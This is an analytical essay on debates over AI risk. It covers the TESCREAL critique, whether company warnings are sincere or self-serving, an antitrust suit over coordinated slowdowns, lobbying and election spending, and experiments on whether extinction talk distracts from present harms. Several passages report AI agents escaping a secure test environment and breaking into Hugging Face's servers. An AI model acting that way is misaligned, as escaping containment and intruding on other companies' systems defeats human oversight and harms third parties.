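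The ideas are harder to trace. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent eugenicist. Early eugenicists wanted to improve the population over generations by controlling who had children. Torres and Gebru argue that transhumanists pursued the same aim through genetic engineering and then AI, and kept a fixation on IQ and other discriminatory attitudes. They also compare the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies to a religion that promises paradise and threatens apocalypse. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and effective accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

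The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts part of this. Brennan says Republicans and Democrats would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and equal laws. In the same way, Brennan argues, Yudkowsky and Andreessen can debate each other only because they share assumptions, such as that AI is among the most important technologies in history and that human minds are not unique. But people who share the premises of a debate can still hold different beliefs, and Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven ideologies as holding all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become immortal or settle the stars. Andreessen may not fully share even the premises, since Brennan later told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world only as much as the internet did.

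Grouping the two camps together hides their most important disagreement for policy, which is whether governments should let companies train more powerful models now. Yudkowsky and Andreessen hold nearly opposite views on that question, although Torres says the camps disagree chiefly about timing and the probability of disaster. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, show how confusing the label can become. They place Andreessen in the longtermist movement and say that his ties to the vice president, JD Vance, helped to move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen regards that agenda as an enemy of progress. He did encourage the confusion by calling himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile for a while, as Torres (2023) noted in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

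The argument from eugenics has a different weakness, since a belief's origin does not show that it is false. Francis Galton, who founded the eugenics movement, also developed the idea of statistical correlation, which researchers now use to measure racial bias in software. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on an effective altruism forum, uses the same method against Torres and Gebru, tracing their talk of secular religion to theological disputes of the early and mid-twentieth century. This does not refute them, just as Huxley's eugenics does not refute Yudkowsky. Torres and Gebru have a stronger case when they quote discriminatory remarks by living members of these movements, because such attitudes, whatever their origin, could affect whose suffering a movement notices.

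Many people who fear AI also came to that fear from outside the movement. Gebru said that Yoshua Bengio "was not in that bundle" and that Geoffrey Hinton had not been in it either. She thinks people close to the movement persuaded them, which may be true, but that doesn't show the arguments were bad. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed the Statement on AI Risk and has written a book against human genetic engineering, which makes him an opponent of transhumanism. Pope Leo XIV warned in May 2026 that AI could weaken democracy and undermine "what it means to be human", in the words of a summary in Faith and Leadership's *Tuesday's News & Ideas* (2026). His concerns are closer to DAIR's than to MIRI's, so his warning is better evidence of widespread alarm about AI than of widespread fear of extinction.

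The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the TESCREAL thesis "highly polemical" and says it leaves out other strands in the history of AI. The thesis remains a useful account of how a few small communities helped to start several AI companies, but it can't establish whether those communities were right about the danger.

### Attacking the rhetoric and wanting the treaty

Critics of the language used about AI can still support a global remedy. Robert Samuels does both in his 2025 book *The Global Solution to AI*. Samuels, who teaches at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and has doctorates in psychology and English, criticises the "rhetoric and ideology" of AI's proponents and traces the technology's political roots "from hippies to Trump". He also warns that machines without human values could overtake us, and he wants global treaties to control them.

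He connects the two by drawing on Sigmund Freud's early *Project for a Scientific Psychology*. He argues that AI lacks both empathy and reason, and that people miss this because they have learned to think of themselves as biological machines. On this view, misleading metaphors are part of the danger, because people who believe that a machine reasons as they do will let it make decisions it should not make. Exposing the metaphors therefore supports the case for regulation.

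Freud's theory of the mind can't settle whether a treaty would work, though, because it doesn't explain how inspectors could find a hidden data centre. Bálint Molnár, who praised the book in *Computing Reviews*, found that its neglect of computational theory weakened its treatment of AI's technical limits. Samuels's own warning also needs the scrutiny he applies to others. Rehak would probably count machines that "overtake" humanity among the misleading stories, because the phrase presents a tool as a rival.

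Torres is another critic who wants a drastic remedy. Brennan reports that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and points out that governments would have to enforce it, with the threat of force if necessary. Gebru coined the term TESCREAL with Torres but has different priorities. When an audience member at the Truthdig event asked what to support instead of a pause, she named three problems to work on: the exploitation of data workers, the spread of machine-written text, and the use of AI against refugees and people wrongly accused of crimes.

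### What would change the remedy

If a worldview rests partly on facts, some discovery ought to make its holders want something else.

| Worldview | Discovery that should matter | Remedy it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Existential-risk thinking | Control gets easier as AI becomes more capable | Ordinary safety rules, and more effort on other dangers |
| Accelerationism | An unregulated model causes mass deaths | Testing before release |
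| Critical AI scholarship | Models escape the control of companies that obey strict laws | International limits on what anyone may build |
| National sovereignty | A state cannot control AI that it owns, or can verify a rival's restraint | An agreement with inspectors |

Longtermists have been the clearest about what would change their priorities. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many of them regard AI as the leading existential risk of this century, so doubts about that risk could make poverty, global health and climate change more attractive causes. Brennan agrees that the dispute with Torres over priorities is about facts. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand, and a longtermist who thought the risk from AI was lower would have reason to campaign on climate change instead.

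MIRI's view is harder to change with evidence, because it expects AI to become dangerous only once it is more capable than people, and today's models can provide only indirect evidence about that. Bareis and colleagues overstate the difficulty when they say that such futures can be neither proven nor disproven, only judged more or less plausible. Researchers can test whether models resist correction, and whether methods that control weaker models also work on stronger ones. A long run of good results would not prove MIRI wrong, but it should make a worldwide halt look less necessary.

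Andreessen's charge of murder can be tested too. Investigators could estimate how many people died because a particular rule delayed a useful product, and compare that with the harm the rule prevented. Yet he presents markets as the best judge of nearly everything, which makes it easy to blame any failure on too much regulation. If strict laws fail to prevent a disaster, critical scholars can likewise say that the laws left companies with too much power. Either explanation may sometimes be correct, but someone who always gives the same one is no longer treating the remedy as a question of fact.

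Technical evidence would be the most relevant to governments. A reliable way to count a rival's chips without revealing secrets would weaken the argument that nobody can verify restraint. If a state had an accident with its own system, governments would have less reason to assume that owning a system means controlling it.

Some commitments would not change with any of these discoveries, because they concern what people value. An effective accelerationist who has no attachment to human beings could accept evidence that AI will replace humanity and still hold the same view. A community would still have its reason to refuse surveillance if face recognition were safe and accurate, and a government that rejects foreign authority on principle could turn away inspectors however good their instruments were.

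## Who gains from the framings

A worldview can explain why someone with nothing to gain fears AI or wants more of it, but many people who speak about AI do have something to gain, and their opponents often point this out. On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI within hours of one another. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, responded by calling the plan from Anthropic's Dario Amodei "regulatory capture", according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry, or some firms in it, shape the rules to their own advantage.

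### Four ways to profit from a warning

A company that warns about its own product could profit in at least four ways. Each predicts different conduct, so outsiders can check.

| How the company gains | What it would then do |
|---|---|
| Costly rules keep smaller rivals out | Support audits and licences for everyone, and resist exemptions for small firms |
| Danger advertises power | Stress what its models can do, especially before a launch or a share sale, and say little about duller faults |
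| The machine takes the blame | Describe accidents as the model's acts, and oppose laws that make developers liable |
| Safety gives cover for a deal among competitors | Slow down only if the others do, and prefer private agreements to law |

The charge of regulatory capture rests on fixed costs. If tests, audits and paperwork cost a developer $10 million a year, they would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company with sales of $10 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up with sales of $10 million. Sacks argued that "big labs can absorb" the costs of Amodei's plan, but that the many small custom models businesses build for their own use could not. The Nation had earlier accused Sam Altman of proposing a system in which only firms rich enough to invest in safety could develop AI. However, OpenAI's written proposal of 2023 exempted projects below a high threshold.

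Amodei's plan also seems to spare the firms Sacks mentions. The passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) put the duties on companies that train or deploy "frontier" models. A firm that adapts a small model to sort its invoices would have no duties unless legislators defined the frontier very broadly. A company trying to catch up with the leaders has more reason to worry, because it might have to pay for audits before it had the leaders' income. But Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to help build the next one. That rule would often slow the leader first, so it would be an unlikely choice for a leader that wanted to keep others behind.

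Exempting small models also carries risks. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that anyone can download and customise, since users may leave them with few safeguards. Legislators who protect small developers from heavy costs may therefore leave some of the danger unregulated. A rule can burden small firms and still be justified, so its effect on competition isn't enough to show regulatory capture.

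Better evidence comes from what companies do when a particular law is about to bind them. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* points out that Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later. *The Nation* adds that he threatened to withdraw OpenAI from the European Union if the EU went ahead with its AI law. This fits a company that wants rules on its own terms, but it could also fit one that supports regulation and thinks a bill is badly drafted. Whether the company offered an equally strict alternative would show which explanation is right.

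Some critics suspect that warnings about AI's dangers also advertise it. The Umbau essay explains that Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and inflates it. If a company boasts that its software can make people buy anything, a critic repeats the boast by warning that the software is destroying free will. Vinsel's example is Shoshana Zuboff's writing on surveillance, which he thinks takes too much marketing at face value. AI companies can also issue such warnings themselves. Karl Bode argues in *Selling You The End Of The World* that executives do this to make their software seem more capable than it is, and to scare lawmakers into passing rules that the executives get to write.

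The timing has encouraged this suspicion. In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option of a pause, days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, according to Scientific American. Two months earlier, it had announced a model called Mythos and withheld it from the public, saying it was too good at finding flaws in software. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said the big companies were jumping on a "hype train". But the timing is weak evidence, because companies growing this fast raise money or launch products so often that almost any warning will fall close to one or the other.

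Bode's version also claims that the companies exaggerate the technology's abilities, which outsiders can sometimes check. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, but that it alarmed cryptographers enough for them to form an emergency review group. The disclosure advertised Anthropic's models, and it also gave the people responsible for encryption information they needed.

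Talk of catastrophe has drawbacks as advertising. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that Washington is losing patience with AI's leaders, who are becoming "a monumental political liability". A marketing department might accept that damage to impress investors, but anyone who explains the talk as marketing has to account for the harm as well as the benefit.

### The antitrust suit

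Of the ways to gain from these framings, only their use as cover for coordination has reached a court so far. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest American labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Six days later, people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California.

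The four named plaintiffs hope to represent subscribers across the country. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, so subscribers will get less for their money. They cite as evidence the public endorsements of 12 September and "Pacing the Frontier", which senior employees of several labs signed in July. They accept that each company may slow down by itself. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

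The plaintiffs still have to show an agreement. Four executives who praise an essay on the same day may have made a deal, or they may share an opinion that each finds convenient. Amodei anticipated this legal difficulty in his September essay, where he wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between the labs "or at least" enabled them.

His later remark that universal compliance requires a law counts somewhat against the charge, since people who want a private deal don't usually ask for government oversight. It doesn't refute the charge, because members of a cartel can also welcome a law that stops the others from cheating. Who would set the pace matters more. If the companies set it together, they decide how hard to compete with one another, whereas a regulator could set a pace that none of them likes. By this test, the voluntary accord that the labs signed at the White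 House on 29 September, in which they promised to police themselves, is more worrying than Amodei's proposed law.

Sacks raised a simpler objection when he asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. They don't need it, but a company that slows down alone may lose ground, which is the prisoner's dilemma again with firms in place of states. Sacks and the plaintiffs object to the same thing for different reasons, and both in effect challenge each company to show some restraint on its own.

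### Ahmadzai's charge

Atal Ahmadzai combines most of these suspicions into one argument. In *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026), published by Foreign Policy In Focus in October, he reasons roughly as follows:

1. An industry that promised to transform humanity for good has suddenly begun to call its product a threat to humanity's existence.
2. It does so by describing software as a living agent that can "go rogue".
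3. This makes the technology look awe-inspiring and hides the human decisions behind its failures.
4. The resulting panic invites rules that protect the companies' power and not the public.
5. The alarm is therefore a corporate strategy, not concern for human welfare.

The warnings are less sudden than he suggests. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the Statement on AI Risk more than three years earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, before Anthropic existed, and links to a research paper from that year. A share sale planned in 2026 can't explain how a ten-year-old belief began, though the belief can still be convenient. The proposed remedy did change in 2026, when company heads who had asked for research and oversight began to ask for a slower pace.

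Ahmadzai's strongest point is about the language used for accidents, and it is much the same as Rehak's. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he says, the industry stressed how independently the model had acted and passed over flawed procedures, excessive ambition, competition and secrecy. It would be accurate to say either "The model escaped from its test environment" or "OpenAI built a test environment that didn't hold, and found out too late." The first description is about a clever machine and makes readers more likely to ask what the machine wanted, while the second is about a company and makes them more likely to ask who approved the test.

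The first description doesn't necessarily protect OpenAI from the consequences. The owner of a dog that bites somebody usually has to pay, and is in a worse position after telling the neighbours that the dog was dangerous. Similarly, a company that has publicly warned that its models may slip out of control can hardly tell a court that nobody could have foreseen it. Talk of rogue machines protects the company only if it also persuades legislators to limit its liability, and Ahmadzai's theory needs evidence of that.

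He supports his theory with the history of corporations, from the East India Company's legal personality to the constitutional rights American courts gave companies in the nineteenth century. Legal personality helped owners avoid responsibility, but it also let people sue the company itself. An AI model has no money to pay damages, so the comparison would become serious if companies asked courts to treat their models as legal persons.

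Whether the proposed rules would protect the companies depends on what they require. Ahmadzai complains that the industry hides its operations "behind the curtain". Amodei's November principles include testing by the government or licensed outsiders, independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and public disclosure of serious incidents. These would expose some of the companies' operations. Legislators could weaken them, and an agency friendly to the industry could fail to enforce them, but a company that wanted only secrecy would have no need to propose them.

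Ahmadzai shows how a company might gain from a panic, and then treats the gain as the reason for the warning. But a company can profit from a warning it would have given anyway. To show that the companies are orchestrating the panic, he would need something like internal plans, or a pattern of warnings that changed with the companies' commercial needs and not with the evidence.

Investigators had that kind of evidence about tobacco. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to findings that smoking was harmful by asking for more research. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI to tobacco, but argues that AI companies have found a different defence, flooding public debate with possible future risks. The comparison is awkward for Kayser-Bril's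 argument because cigarette makers denied that their product was dangerous, while AI's leaders insist that theirs could be. The cigarette companies' strategy is closer to that of people who answer every proposed AI rule by asking for more evidence of harm.

### Who gains from dismissing the warnings

Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He also suggested that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic as part of an "orchestrated" effort (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). The resignation had set off much of the September debate. Calling it orchestrated implies that somebody planned it, so the claim needs the same sort of evidence as Ahmadzai's charge.

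The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes Sacks as a venture capitalist with extensive investments in AI and accuses him of steering federal policy to benefit the industry. The group campaigns against corporate influence, but his investments are still a reason to check his claims about the burden of regulation. His point that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small firms holds regardless of those investments.

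An industry can also capture policy by preventing rules. Chip companies lose orders if their customers train fewer models, and start-up investors want to sell their shares before any regulator slows growth. Both benefit most when AI is described as powerful but safe enough to leave alone. The race framing gives them an argument for leaving it alone. Researchers at the AI Now Institute describe how the logic of an arms race makes any restraint on corporate power look like an obstacle to national security, and therefore unpatriotic. A testable prediction is that a company will mention China most often when a law threatens its business.

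Governments gain from both framings, depending on their position. A country in the lead can use the race framing to justify subsidies and secrecy. One that is behind can appeal to humanity to slow the leader or to claim a share of the technology, as poorer countries have openly done at the UN. Politicians also have private interests. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) says that AI companies joined in giving millions of dollars to Donald Trump's second inaugural committee, and that the donors then gained influence over policy. The donors may have bought that influence, but the order of events is also consistent with a president who already disliked regulation and companies that wanted to be on good terms with him.

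Campaigners and scholars compete for money and attention too. The Umbau essay describes competition for research funds as one of the races in AI, and adds that technology companies often sponsor critical research, citing Microsoft's funding of the AI Now Institute. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* accuses some critics of AI of exaggerating threats to frighten the public into extreme measures, and says that news coverage often feeds the fear. It grants that AI can pose real dangers and that many critics argue calmly. But calm argument is a poor way to attract readers or donors, while articles that warn of killer machines and articles that expose such warnings as marketing both draw attention.

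The subscribers' lead lawyer in the antitrust suit, Nick Rowley, attacked the companies' slowdown with the same warning of extinction that they had used to justify it. He said that AI "could kill us all" if private companies controlled its safety through agreements among themselves. Class-action lawyers are usually paid out of what they win, so he too has an interest in the outcome. It is still fair to ask whether private agreements are a safe way to control AI.

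### Lobbying and election money

Companies' spending provides some evidence of what they want from governments. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) covers a group of technology companies and their trade associations. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* summarises Financial Times figures for the first half of the year. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) and POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) give counts for the third quarter.

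| Who | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 technology and AI companies and their trade groups | January to March | $20 million | Issue One |
| Google | January to June | About $6.5 million | digi.no |
| Microsoft | January to June | About $5 million | digi.no |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million | digi.no |
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million | digi.no |
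| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million | Gold |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | July to September | About $7.5 million | POGO |

In the first half of the year, Google alone spent more on lobbying than Anthropic and OpenAI together, but the newer companies are catching up. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending and OpenAI almost doubled its own. POGO found that combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia in the third quarter of 2025 rose 61 per cent from a year earlier, to about $4.7 million. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia in the second quarter, when Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $3.17 million. POGO's totals imply that Nvidia spent much more, so the two counts probably cover different things.

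These sums don't show what the lobbyists asked for. POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight, and that members of Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI. A company would hire lobbyists to strengthen such bills as well as to defeat them.

The election money is larger and its purpose is clearer. The Campaign Legal Center found that political groups received more than $180 million before the 2026 midterm elections from OpenAI, Anthropic and a few individuals, including Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Much of the money went to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they operate independently of candidates.

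Money from the AI industry funds two rival political networks. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, got its money from OpenAI's president, Brockman, and from investors in the company. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the super PACs backed by people close to OpenAI want to block state AI laws and punish the lawmakers who push them. Public First was set up to oppose Leading the Future and says it supports tighter regulation. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of the money was spent on elections.

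Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. An advocate for AI safety told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. Public First shows that this is an exaggeration and undermines any theory that the whole industry is following one plan.

Brockman's conduct is harder to interpret. On 30 November, after a year in which he had helped fund a campaign against state regulation, he and Altman published a memo calling for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. He may be insincere, but a person could consistently want a few limits that apply to every leading lab and oppose fifty different state laws. That position would suit OpenAI very well, since the company would avoid the rules most likely to bind it soon and leave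 the others for later.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) calculates that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs spent $250 million, including $170 million from the cryptocurrency side, and that most of the money in competitive races supported losing candidates. Both it and *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) report that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. A charge of capture therefore needs to show what the industry got, not only that it had an interest in influencing a law.

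### Words, conduct and costly signals

Economists call an act a costly signal if it would be expensive for a speaker who did not mean what they said. Such an act is better evidence of sincerity than a warning, which a company can issue at little expense. For an AI company, costly signals include cancelling a release, delaying a model or moving researchers away from work that earns money.

Anthropic says it has done some of this. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a passage in which Amodei writes that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He calls this "very substantial" because American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. He says no incident forced the decision. A commenter on the post points out that Anthropic is also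 moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work.

Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, agrees that the plan is a step in the right direction but is less impressed by how much it would delay dangerous abilities. The project's model puts the median delay at only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. He expects more from another of Amodei's commitments, an experiment in which Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new model for research on better ones. If the company kept to this throughout the period of rapid progress, AI that can fully automate AI research would be delayed by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

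Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A six-week delay could lose Anthropic customers and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives. A loss to the company is evidence of its sincerity, but whether the delay works as a remedy depends on its effect on the world. Outsiders would also find the loss hard to verify, since they don't know whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November.

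OpenAI's record is mixed as well. In September it shelved the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had fallen short in its alignment tests, according to Reuters. Fortune reported in the same month that the company was pausing training for a second time, after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment. A pause that follows an embarrassing failure is weaker evidence of sincerity than a voluntary one, because a cynical company would also want to be seen to respond. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new flagship models in November and called for limits at the end of that month. The releases reveal little about motive. Critics see hypocrisy in them, but a company head who truly believed that restraint by one firm achieves nothing would also keep releasing models.

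A costly act can be much stronger evidence of sincerity than a speech, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a listener thinks a company head is equally likely to be sincere or merely strategic. A sincere head would give a speech about the danger with a probability of 0.9, and a strategic one with a probability of 0.8, since the speech is free. Hearing the speech multiplies the listener's odds of sincerity by 0.9 / 0.8, raising them from 1 to 1.125, or a probability of 53 per cent. The company then delays a model at real expense. A sincere head would do that with a probability of 0.3 and a strategic one with a probability of 0.05, so the delay multiplies the odds by six.

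| What the listener learns | Odds of sincerity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The head gives a speech | 1.125 to 1 | 53% |
| The company also makes a costly delay | 6.75 to 1 | 87% |

The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.05. If the delay does the company little harm, or makes good publicity before a share sale, a strategic head might choose it with a probability of 0.2. The speech and the delay together would then put the probability of sincerity at only 63 per cent. The calculation also treats the two acts as separate pieces of evidence, so the delay adds less if both were part of one publicity plan. If the company doesn't delay anything, the probability of sincerity falls only to 45 per cent, because in this example most sincere heads don't delay their models either.

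### Mixed motives

People are often both sincere and strategic. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists because they thought drinking was wrong and the bootleggers because the bans removed their legal competition. A single company head can have both kinds of motive. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, may fear that AI will escape human control and also want his company to beat its competitors.

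When people have mixed motives, their self-interest is likely to show more in the remedy they choose than in how they describe the danger. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland, who has no AI model to sell, wants American developers to pause as soon as possible while their government negotiates with China. Amodei's remedy lets Anthropic keep building. He may have chosen it because he thinks it is the safest course, because it suits his company, or because people more easily believe that a course is safe when it suits them.

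In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can make AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race, has had two profitable quarters in a row and is preparing to sell shares while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf argues that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, it would be wrong to let the industry police itself, because companies would be judging matters that affect their own profits.

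None of this settles whether AI is dangerous. Rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy. Suppose a listener puts the chance of a serious danger at 20 per cent. An expert then gives a warning, which the listener believes is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The listener's estimate should rise to 33 per cent. Later the listener discovers that the expert was paid and would have given the same warning in either case. The warning is now worthless as evidence, so the estimate should return to 20 per cent. People who commit the genetic fallacy lower it towards zero instead, which treats a paid warning as evidence of safety.

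The same applies to reassurance. If an investor would call the danger a panic whatever the facts, that statement is no reason to relax or to be frightened. The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence than either speaker's word, because it happened on another company's servers, and that company's engineers could examine the damage themselves.

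## Effects on public opinion and attention

Since at least 2023, critics have argued that warnings about extinction, even sincere and accurate ones, can do harm by taking attention away from more urgent problems. That year *Nature* published an editorial, which Price disputes, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". El Louadi records that in November 2025 Meredith Whittaker, the head of the messaging service Signal, said AI was "already killing us today" through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and the concentration of power.

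Critics argue that talk of extinction is a distraction because it draws concern, money or lawmaking away from the harm AI already does. This claim is about the effects of such talk, and it could be true whether or not the danger is real.

### Who might be distracted

An essay in Noema suggests that talk of extinction could distract regulators, the public and AI researchers. Evidence about one of these groups is a poor guide to the others, and the charge has at least three versions:

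- Individuals worry less about biased software, say, after reading about extinction. Researchers can test this by showing people different texts.
- Editors give extinction the space that present harm would have had. Testing this takes counts of news coverage over several years.
- Legislatures, regulators and funders spend time and money on extinction that they would have spent on present harm. Testing this takes records of hearings, staff and grants, and some idea of what these bodies would have done otherwise.

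Without that comparison, the same figures can support either side. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles on AI a month, 60 of them about present harm. After a wave of warnings, it publishes 150 a month, 70 of them about present harm. The share has fallen from 60 to 47 per cent, which looks like distraction, but readers now get ten more articles about present harm. Without the warnings, the newspaper might have published 60 such articles, or 90, since AI was becoming bigger news anyway.

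### Experiments on readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks makes individuals less concerned about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines on one topic: catastrophic risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not tone.

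Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed the ratings. "Unclear" marks results that, after correcting for the number of tests, could easily be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance alone.

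| What participants rated | Scale | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, unclear |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May), unclear | +0.11, unclear |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May), unclear | +0.07, unclear |

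The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe and did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. The best evidence that the headlines distract people from other concerns is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and did not recur in June. The June figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the headlines probably did not lower Americans' ratings by more than about 0.2 points out of ten. But half of the May participants were British and none of the June participants were, so the fall could still be real among British readers.

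In all the groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than catastrophe. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they were picturing human extinction. A ten-point scale may not let people rate extinction much higher than immediate harm.

Another drawback of ratings is that people can rate every danger highly. Someone might give both dangers eight out of ten and then donate only to a group that works on extinction. A ranking would test priorities better. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings in the first two experiments but based their main conclusion on the ratings.

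Participants also read the headlines only once and answered straight away, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or what several years of such headlines do. By 2024, many people in the group that read nothing had probably already seen warnings about extinction. If those warnings had lowered everyone's concern about present harm, a comparison between the groups would miss it. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems, which fits the evidence better than the paper's title does.

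### Editors, funders and lawmakers

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reply that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open whether talk of extinction affects public agendas, funding, whose expertise counts and what regulators focus on. All of these could change while ordinary people's worries stay the same. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that elites and institutions mostly determine policy when the public doesn't care much about an issue. They cite a June 2025 survey of five Western countries in which people ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. Talk of extinction could therefore distract a few dozen officials without any change in the polls.

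Many critics worry mainly about where officials direct their attention. An article in Scientific American accuses AI companies of using weak research to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Britain's House of Lords also warned that fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Critics of the race framing make a similar charge. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says the framing is "crowding out meaningful policy".

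Swoboda and colleagues give the most careful philosophical examination of the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. They reconstruct it as the claim that such talk has four effects, which together cause the distraction. For each effect, they ask whether it has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

- More hype and investment: funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation.
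- Executives who dominate the debate: these people already had money and influence.
- Companies that talk mainly about the future: in February 2024 the head of Google called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its own image generator "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline.
- Politicians who legislate mainly for the future: President Biden's order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

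They conclude that the charge is "largely unsupported", though they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias from a model's training data could reduce discrimination but do nothing to prevent extinction.

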